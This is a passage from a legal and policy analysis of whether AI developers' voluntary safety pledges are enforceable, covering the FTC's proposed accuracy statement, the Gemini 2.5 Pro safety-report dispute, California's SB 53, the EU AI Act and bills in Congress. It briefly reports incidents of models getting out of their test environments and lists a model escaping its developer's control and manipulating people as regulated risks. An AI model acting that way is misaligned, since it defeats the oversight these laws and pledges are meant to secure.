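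### The proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC published a more ambitious theory on 1 July 2026, in its proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The vote was 2–0 (FTC, 2026). An executive order had required the agency to explain when its deception authority overrides state laws that require AI companies to alter truthful output. According to the proposal, companies have led consumers to expect AI systems to aim for accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly designs its system to pursue some other goal may deceive them, even if it never expressly promised neutrality.

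The proposal is not final. Comments closed on 31 July, and PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported afterwards that the agency had not said when it might adopt a final version. There is no sign that it has adopted one since. Even a final statement would mainly explain how the FTC interprets Section 5, and courts would not have to agree.

Though the proposal is about political bias, its reasoning could extend to safety. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) argues that it would apply equally to other reasonable user expectations, such as that a company will keep their data reasonably secure or recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's. Moriarty, who advised Khan at the FTC, thinks the agency has created a "road map for aggressive enforcement" that future commissioners could use. On this theory, if a developer has publicly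 committed to outside testing, users might reasonably expect it to follow through, and the developer would have to tell them clearly if the testing stopped.

Moriarty also identifies a weakness in the theory. In the 1984 case of *International Harvester*, which concerned tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, FTC staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe, so staying silent about a danger is deceptive. The commission rejected that argument because a rule against "pure omissions" would have almost no limits, and treated the company's silence as unfair instead. A safety pledge could help the FTC avoid this problem. If a developer has promised testing and repeated the promise to its customers, the FTC can compare that statement with the facts, rather than relying on the customers' assumption that some testing took place.

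One of a company's pledges might also conflict with the proposal. The White House commitments of 2023 include research on avoiding harmful bias. According to Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, the FTC says that changing a model's answers "in response to political or public pressure" could raise concerns. A company that adjusted its model to honour the pledge without telling users could thus face a complaint if the next administration considered the change deceptive. It could reduce the risk by telling users prominently what it had changed.

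Ferguson's position on cases about safety claims is less clear. He dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI, to the Justice Department, writing that the complaint misapplied Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is still secret, but Moriarty notes that attorneys general in Utah, Texas and Arkansas took action against Snap at around the same time, alleging that it had called the chatbot safe for children even though the chatbot gave a 13-year-old dangerous advice. If the FTC's complaint was similar, Ferguson objected to a fairly ordinary deception case. The subpoenas of October 2026 suggest that he may since have become more willing to bring one. In them, the FTC asked for marketing materials and documents on safety incidents, and it would need both to show that a company's claims were false.

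Under the present policy, FTC lawyers would be much more likely to get approval for some kinds of pledge cases than for others. Suppose a developer promised the White House that it would test its models for misuse, skipped the tests, and released a model that criminals used to break into a hospital's computers. A complaint that the developer had sold a dangerous tool would conflict with the reasoning in Rytr, and a complaint that it had broken its promise to the White House would have no clear basis in Section 5. But if the developer had told the hospital, or customers in general, that outside experts had tested the model, a complaint about that claim would resemble the one against Workado.

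## Have companies broken these pledges, and what followed?

Critics have accused several AI companies of breaking their pledges. The most prominent accusation concerns Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Companies have published some safety information late or not at all, but it is usually hard to say whether this broke a pledge, because the pledge left a term undefined or set no deadline.

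### What companies have disclosed

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had joined the White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage in the White House text. Red-teaming, for example, became three indicators: whether the company tests its models internally, whether it uses outside experts, and whether the tests cover every risk on the White House's list. A company got a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the passage describes. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled disagreements.

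The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had joined only about five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that joined in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Scores also varied a good deal between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind the score |
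|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | Eight companies made no audio or image models and got full marks anyway |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported what its models can do, but far fewer reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Phrases such as "protecting children" are too broad to judge consistently |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 got a point for joining the same government-run consortium |
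| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every listed risk |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Eleven companies scored zero, or ten if Palantir's disputed marks count |

The paper has two figures for the security of model weights because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. This commitment has the lowest average with either figure.

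A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, so the company may still have acted. Only the commitment on public reporting requires companies to publish what they have done, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. Google, for example, got no point for sharing information with governments. Yet it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* by the Fortune journalists Nolan and Kahn (2025).

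High scores need similar caution, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even if a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

The result on safety evaluations comes closest to showing a breach, because a company that promised to report them can break that promise by not publishing anything. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received the point for reporting them. The other 11 companies might reply that their models were not powerful enough for the commitments to apply. That defence is stronger under the July 2023 scope clause than under the broader September one.

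The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their 480 decisions, and the paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments. If two researchers on the same project read the commitments differently that often, a judge hearing a contract claim could easily find many of them too indefinite to enforce.

Some companies have published accounts of how they kept the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept these accounts. Meta counted publicly releasing information about its models as information sharing, but the researchers gave that point only for sharing beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a scheme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but did not specify that the scheme covers its AI systems. These accounts may carry more legal risk than the original pledges, because each is a factual claim the company makes in its own name.

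### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, 12 weeks after the study's cut-off. It announced that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no safety report with it. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that there was no report yet because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish one when the model was ready for its production launch. But TIME reported that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

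On 9 April Nolan and Kahn reported that Google appeared to have broken the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct the G7 countries drew up in October 2023. They had asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, and Google had not answered.

On 16 April, 22 days after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google published its model card, a document describing how a model works and how its developer tested it. The card was six pages long by Fortune's count and eight by TIME's, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card "meager" and suspected that Google had not finished its tests before the release. A Google spokesperson told them it was "inaccurate"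 to suggest that the company had reneged on its commitments.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available. On 28 April, Google published more detail in a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. It had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document did not name the "third-party external testers" it mentioned. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

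The dispute became political on 29 August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and the group's page now lists 63. They included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, along with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), they accused the company of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and asked it to:

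- treat any model that the public can use as "deployed";
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and give the dates of their tests.

Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It said its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also gave TIME the details that journalists had been requesting since April. The outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and the UK AI Security Institute received the model only after its public release.

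### Did Google break its word?

The White House commitments require a report on each significant public release within scope. Google would have trouble arguing that the model was out of scope, since it had advertised the model as better than its competitors. Calling the model "experimental" doesn't help Google's case much either, because the commitment covers "public releases" and millions of people could use the model.

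Google's best defence is that the commitment sets no deadline, so a report published after 22 days, with more detail 12 days later, still counts. Critics can answer that the report is supposed to include the tests a company used to judge whether the model was fit for deployment. A company should have those results by the release date, so it has little reason to hold them back. The critics' argument fits the commitment's purpose better, but to find a definite breach, a court would have to supply a deadline that the drafters left out.

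The Seoul commitments require companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did, and its critics have not shown otherwise. PauseAI's briefing paper for the letter, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, claims only that Google violated the "spirit" of this part of the commitments, by publishing late and by not mentioning outside tests at first. The commitments require companies to consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

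The late access for the British institute embarrassed Google but probably did not break the pledge. According to the copy in AGORA, the Seoul text mentions evaluations by companies' "home governments", which it defines as the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. Google DeepMind is based in London, but the company on the Seoul list is Google, whose home government is American. The earlier summit at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, did not give the institute a right of access either. Its declaration called for more transparency from AI developers, but governments signed it, not companies, so access remained voluntary.

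The critics' best argument rests on paragraph VIII, which requires companies to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help assess their models' risks. The words "if at all" would have let Google reply that no government was involved, but it still had to reply. PauseAI calls its silence an explicit violation. Google could respond that the paragraph has no deadline and does not require a separate explanation for each model, so a general account of its outside testing would be enough. That reading is possible, but it is a weak excuse for leaving a direct question unanswered for more than four months.

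Google might also rely on the clause that lets companies' approaches evolve, since it announced a policy in the model card of publishing one technical report per model family. But the Seoul text requires companies to publish their reasons for such changes, and Google gave none in the passage announcing the policy.

### Defences in other cases

OpenAI avoided the question of timing by denying that its pledge applied. When it launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report, its spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025). OpenAI's reason was that its o3 and o4-mini models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

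This defence is fairly strong under the Seoul commitments, which cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Under the July 2023 White House wording, its strength depends on which date "current" refers to. If it refers to the day of release, GPT-4.1 was probably exempt, but if it refers to July 2023, OpenAI owed a report because GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4.

Even if OpenAI was right about the wording, a model can be dangerous without being the most capable. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose evaluation had found some risks below the level at which OpenAI would withhold a model. Without a report, outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4.1's risks reached that level.

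Other companies could use the same defences as Google. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's with Gemini. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's first one. The White House commitments list topics that a report "should include" but don't specify how much detail each requires.

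xAI had published no safety report at all for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, when TIME covered the parliamentarians' letter at the end of August. But xAI never joined the White House commitments, so it had not promised a report on each major release. A critic would have to use the more general Seoul pledge to report publicly on what models can do and where they fall short.

Companies can also change the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul. OpenAI revised its own in April 2025, the week it launched GPT-4.1. It would no longer assess models for persuasion, meaning the ability to manipulate people, before releasing them. According to Kahn and Nolan, it would also consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some experts were alarmed, while others praised OpenAI for being open about the changes.

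Dropping persuasion was probably consistent with the Seoul commitments as long as OpenAI explained why. The provision on competitors is harder to defend. In Seoul, companies committed not to deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and the text makes no exception for what competitors do. OpenAI could point out that the text lets companies consider "deployment contexts" when they set thresholds, and argue that releasing a model adds less risk if a similar one is already available. But that reasoning would allow every company to relax its standards as soon as the least careful one did, which seems contrary to the point of a joint pledge.

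### The legal theories applied to Gemini

An FTC deception case would probably depend on whether Google's statements were likely to mislead consumers. Google had promised reports but set no date for them, so the delay alone did not make the promise false. Its statement that the UK institute had checked Gemini 2.5 would be easier to challenge, since many readers would assume that the check came before release. But the statement was literally true, and Google told TIME the actual order of events. Google also made the statement in response to journalists' questions rather than in advertising, which would strengthen a First Amendment defence.

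The main obstacle to a contract claim would be consideration, because no government gave Google anything in return for its reports. The parliamentarians who signed the letter would face a second obstacle, since nobody had promised them anything individually.

A claim of **promissory estoppel** would probably fail because it would be hard to show that the government relied on the pledges. The British government might argue that it put off legislation because companies had promised to be open about their tests. But according to TIME, ministers were reportedly holding back in February 2025, before the Gemini release, to align more closely with the Trump administration. The institute could have a small claim in American law if it had reserved staff to test Gemini before release, but there is no public evidence that it did.

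**Misleading a government.** A prosecutor would have to prove that Google did not intend to keep its pledges when it made them in 2023 and 2024. The evidence mostly suggests that Google did intend to keep them. It gave earlier Gemini models to the British institute, and by the end of 2024 it had published enough to earn the point for reporting safety evaluations in the study by Wang and colleagues. Its late report in 2025 looks more like the result of a change in priorities than evidence of a lie two years earlier. Google made its disputed remarks about testing to journalists, so they are also poor evidence of a false statement to officials.

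### What followed in practice

Google faced public criticism and further questions. The press reports on the dispute and PauseAI's own documents mention no lawsuit, fine or regulatory investigation. The parliamentarians did not ask for any of these or accuse Google of breaking a law. PauseAI describes the Seoul commitments as voluntary and "not enforced in any jurisdiction", and one of its stated aims was to make later AI regulation easier to pass.

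In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses a test of accountability that fits this dispute. Outsiders must be able to see what a company does, and some body must be able to make the company justify its actions and to impose consequences. In Google's case, the information came late, journalists did most of the questioning, and nobody had the power to impose a penalty under the pledge. Rost calls voluntary commitments by AI developers the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements compared, which range from sentencing software to medical devices.

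Public pressure may still have had some effect. Google published more about its tests in the weeks after Fortune's first report, and named some of its testers when TIME asked about the letter. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists dated cards for many later models, including one for Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025, but the dates record the latest update, so they don't prove each card appeared on the day of release. Google DeepMind also promised the institute priority access to its models in a later memorandum with the British government, though the memorandum is expressly non-binding. Google might have taken some of these steps anyway, since it had already promised a fuller report in April.

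Critics mostly concluded that governments should replace the pledges with law. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working". In July 2026 Hassabis himself called for an American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced models and coordinate a slowdown across the industry if dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

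The FTC took a more serious official step in October 2026, when it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. But it isn't clear that a broken pledge led to the subpoenas, since the FTC could have sent them even if the companies had made no promises to a government.

### Early compliance with the 2026 accord

It is too early to judge whether companies are keeping the 2026 accord. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments before the companies signed the accord, so those incidents did not breach it. A new incident would not necessarily breach it either, because the accord calls for controls "to ensure" that models do not hack, and a model could break in somewhere because a company's controls failed, even though the company had them in place.

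The accord originally had no deadlines, but officials and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December 2026. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports these dates from a White House statement:

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 | The companies "agreed" |
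| Have minimum standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The companies "committed" |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" |

A company that has no auditor on 1 January 2027 will have missed a definite date, which Google's critics could never show about Gemini. Missing the board meeting would be less clearly a broken pledge, since a company can aim to hold a meeting and fail. The dates come from a White House statement, so anyone using them against a company would first have to show that it had agreed to them. The steps that Reuters lists do not include publishing the auditor's name or findings, so the public might know that a company had hired an auditor but not who it was or what it found.

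## When does a statute turn a pledge into a duty?

A legislature can push companies to keep their safety pledges without rewriting each pledge as a law. It can make companies publish their safety plans and follow them, as California has done. It can give legal advantages to companies that sign a code, as the European Union has done. It can also let a regulator punish companies that break promises in their customer documents, a power the US Department of Transportation has used. California's law affects the AI pledges most directly, because it covers the kind of safety framework that companies promised in Seoul.

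### California: publish a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The law applies whether or not a company has signed a pledge, so it avoids a problem that Londoño of the Cato Institute sees in the 2026 accord: a new company could reach the frontier without having agreed to anything.

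A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the types the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, mitigations, outside assessments and the security of unreleased model weights.

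A statute turns a pledge into a duty when it requires a developer to "comply with" its own framework. If the framework says the developer will not release a model with dangerous biological knowledge until outside experts have tested the safeguards, a developer that releases one without the tests has broken the law. The state does not have to prove that the developer misled a consumer, received anything in exchange for its promise or caused anyone to rely on it.

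Under SB 53, the developer largely decides what it has to comply with. The law requires it to describe its thresholds but doesn't specify how strict they should be, so a company with a vague framework has less to violate than one that made precise promises. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments allow much the same thing, but under SB 53 a company that weakens its framework in secret risks a penalty.

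The law is firmer about timing. A developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. If this rule had been in force in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had exceeded the computing threshold, Google could not have argued that its report had no deadline. Calling the model "experimental" would not have exempted it, because a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Whether GPT-4.1 was a frontier model, which OpenAI denied, would have depended on how much computing power went into it, not on how it compared with o3.

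### False statements under SB 53

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. Large developers also must not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both rules cover statements outside advertising, including those consumers are unlikely to hear. If a chief executive falsely told the president in a private meeting that the company was following its framework, California could have a case even if the FTC would not.

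A company's statement is exempt only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The California Assembly's analysis shows that legislators added this exception while amending the bill. An executive who sincerely believed that outsiders had tested a model, but had ignored several emails saying that they hadn't, would probably fail the second condition. The California clause is therefore easier to enforce than the federal false-statements law, under which a prosecutor must prove a deliberate lie.

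The clause covers catastrophic risk, so a false claim about testing for bias falls outside it unless the claim also concerns the framework. The clause also extends beyond commercial speech, so a company could raise a stronger First Amendment defence against its enforcement than against a complaint about a sales page.

Only the state attorney general can sue for these violations, not customers or competitors. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, though a company could commit several violations. If employees who assess or manage the most serious risks report a violation, the Act forbids their employer to punish them, and they can sue if it does. This protection could matter a great deal, since the best evidence that a company is ignoring its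 framework is usually inside the company.

The legislature found in the Act that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. It didn't rely on voluntary practice because it also found that "not all developers" were reporting enough to protect the public.

Governor Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York followed with the RAISE Act (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026, *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*), and Illinois with SB 315. Both take effect in January 2027 and resemble SB 53 in most respects. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California usually gives them 15 days, and it can fine a company up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The Illinois law is the first in any state to require annual independent audits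 of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The companies that signed the 2026 accord said they were committed to outside audits, but from 2028 any company the Illinois law covers must hire an auditor whether or not it signed.

### Europe: sign a code and gain an easier way to comply

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on all companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. It states these duties in short, general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in much more detail how a company can fulfil them.

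Signing the code is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a company can rely on the code to show that it is meeting its duties until the EU has agreed formal technical standards. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in some other adequate way. Meta has the same legal duties as Google but may have to explain in more detail how it meets them.

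A signatory that departs from the code does not automatically break the law, because the Commission fines companies for infringing the Act. A signatory that skips an evaluation the code calls for could still argue that it assessed the risk properly by another method, but it would have given up the easiest way to prove it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, so signing can affect the amount.

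Article 93 turns pledges into duties more directly. If the Commission is considering measures against a company over a systemic risk and the company offers commitments to reduce it, the Commission can make those commitments binding by formal decision. The FTC gets a similar result when it settles a case through a consent order, as it did with Google in 2011, but a company that makes a pledge at a White House ceremony has not agreed to such an order.

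The duties have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. It had said that for the first year it would treat signatories still implementing the code as acting in good faith, and that year has ended. The absence of a fine by December 2026 would be little evidence of how strict the Commission will be, because it must investigate and hear the company's side before imposing one.

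The EU code of practice has legal effect only because the AI Act had already created the duties it covers. American companies signed the White House commitments without such a statute in place, so signing could not simplify or prove compliance with one.

### Airlines: put the promise in a document the regulator can enforce

The third method began with an event similar to the one at the White House in 2023. In August 2022 the US transportation secretary, Pete Buttigieg, wrote to the heads of the largest American airlines, urging them to take better care of passengers when a delay or cancellation was the airline's fault. He said his department would soon publish a comparison of what each airline offered. The airlines started improving their offers before the comparison appeared. All ten of the largest eventually promised meals for waits of three hours or more, and nine promised hotel rooms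 for overnight delays.

No law required the airlines to provide meals or hotels, but they wrote their promises to do so into their customer service plans. A federal regulation of 2009, since amended, required each airline to adopt such a plan and "adhere to the plan's terms". The Department of Transportation could therefore seek a civil penalty from an airline that left passengers without the promised hotel rooms. It did not have to argue about consideration or about whether anyone had read the plan.

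Passengers may also be able to enforce an airline's promises if they form part of the ticket contract. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent-flyer scheme sued after American reduced the value of miles they had already earned. The Supreme Court held that federal law overrode their claims under Illinois's consumer-protection statute, because Congress had barred states from regulating airline prices and services. It allowed the contract claim because that claim would only hold the airline to its own "self-imposed undertakings". Congress could similarly block state AI safety rules while letting customers enforce what a developer had promised them.

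No federal rule requires AI developers to write down their safety promises to customers and keep them, as airlines must do with their customer service plans. Such a rule would not have to specify any tests. But it would share the main weakness of the airline method, because a developer could drop a promise it regretted, just as an airline could remove an offer of hotel rooms from its plan.

### Have the 2023 commitments expired?

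The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. California and the EU now have laws on some of those issues. The table compares these laws with the eight commitments.

| White House commitment | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks | Adversarial testing of models with systemic risk |
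| Information sharing | Incident reports to the state, but no sharing between companies | Incident reports to officials, but no general sharing between companies |
| Security of model weights | Large developers must describe their security and follow what they describe | Adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | The public can report critical incidents to the state | No comparable duty to reward outsiders |
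| Watermarking | Nothing, though a separate California law deals with it | Providers must mark AI-generated content |
| Public reporting | A report with each new frontier model, mostly on uses and catastrophic risks | Mainly technical documents for officials and business customers |
| Research on societal risks | Nothing | No duty to carry out such research |
| Society's greatest challenges | Nothing | Nothing |

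Based on this table, a company could make a respectable argument that the commitments have ended. The clause does not require the regulations to be federal, or even American. They need only cover "substantially" the same issues, which allows for gaps and is less than imposing the same duties. Testing, security, watermarking and public reporting are the most concrete parts of the 2023 list, and each is addressed by at least one of the two laws. The last two commitments are so vague that it is hard to imagine any regulation covering them, so if they counted, the end condition could never be met.

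On the other hand, the White House presented the commitments as a step toward binding obligations, and readers in 2023 would have expected those obligations to come from the federal government. The subject matter also differs more than the table's short descriptions suggest. The 2023 commitment on public reporting includes effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias, whereas SB 53 is about mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without publishing anything about discrimination.

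The laws also don't apply to all 16 companies. A participant that has never trained a model above California's computing threshold has no duties under SB 53, and the EU's rules cover the European market. It would be odd if Google's obligations in California ended the commitments of a smaller company that the same law doesn't cover. The commitments could perhaps end at different times for different companies, but nothing in the clause's wording suggests that.

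Events after 2023 also support the second side. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with two of the eight subjects, testing and the security of model weights. Apple joined the commitments nine months later, while the order was still in force (Trump revoked it in January 2025). Neither Apple nor the White House can have thought that the partial overlap had ended the commitments.

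The commitments as a whole have probably not expired. The argument that they have is strongest on the security of model weights, for a company subject to both California and EU law, and weakest on societal risks. It would become much stronger if Congress passed a law on testing and reporting.

Because the companies only "intend" to continue, the clause matters mostly in a deception case. A company could argue that it had warned readers from the start that the commitments were temporary, and the FTC would reply that no ordinary reader could tell whether "substantially the same issues" had been covered. It is also unclear what would happen if a court struck down SB 53 or Congress overrode it. The commitments last "until" regulations take effect, and nothing in the wording revives them if those regulations later no longer apply.

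### Bills in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law turning any of the three pledges into a general duty. The most developed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

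The bill copies, almost word for word, SB 53's central requirement that large developers publish a safety framework and comply with it. The main gap in the California law is that a company can protect itself by promising very little. The bill addresses this by directing a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for the frameworks within 180 days. Large developers would also need an auditor with no financial interest in the company to check each year whether they were following their frameworks.

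The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face a further assessment by a government-licensed organisation. The 2026 accord lets each company choose its own auditor, who doesn't need a licence. Londoño counts that as an advantage because it avoids the usual problems of government licensing, but it also means nobody has to check whether the auditor is competent or independent.

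Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that violated this part of the bill could face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks carries no penalty.

Senators have made less progress. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that negotiators in mid-September were considering a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance a bill requiring advanced AI systems to have a "kill switch". Rand Paul of Kentucky objected that such an open-ended rule might even affect software that doctors use to check prescriptions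 (Anews, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) said it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election.

On the day of the White House accord, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to get the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks*, attributes the account of the objection to Warner's office. The objection blocked the bill without a vote, so the episode doesn't show how many senators supported it.

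To support a promissory estoppel claim, a government lawyer would need to show that Congress held back because of the accord, and one senator's objection on the same day is poor evidence of that. Cruz was already backing a different bipartisan bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner had declined two weeks earlier to endorse that bill as a first step, complaining that much of it concerned reporting incidents after they had happened. Before any company signed the accord, the two men evidently already disagreed about what a law should do.

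### Attempts to override state law

Federal law can override, or "preempt", state law, so a new federal law could displace the only American statutes that now give safety frameworks legal force. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In July 2025, however, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

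In December 2025, the Trump administration issued an executive order that directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). He is right that the order does not repeal any state law. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC's proposed policy statement would not itself preempt any state law either.

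Congress could turn pledges into duties by statute, and the dispute is now over what kind of statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version of Obernolte and Trahan's plan. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal law a "floor" instead, so that more protective state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

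At a panel in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for one national standard because conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted Congress to deal with catastrophic risks but opposed broad preemption. He objected to blocking state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers's concern about small companies hardly applies to SB 53, whose heaviest duties cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It is a stronger objection to letting each state define a safety incident differently.

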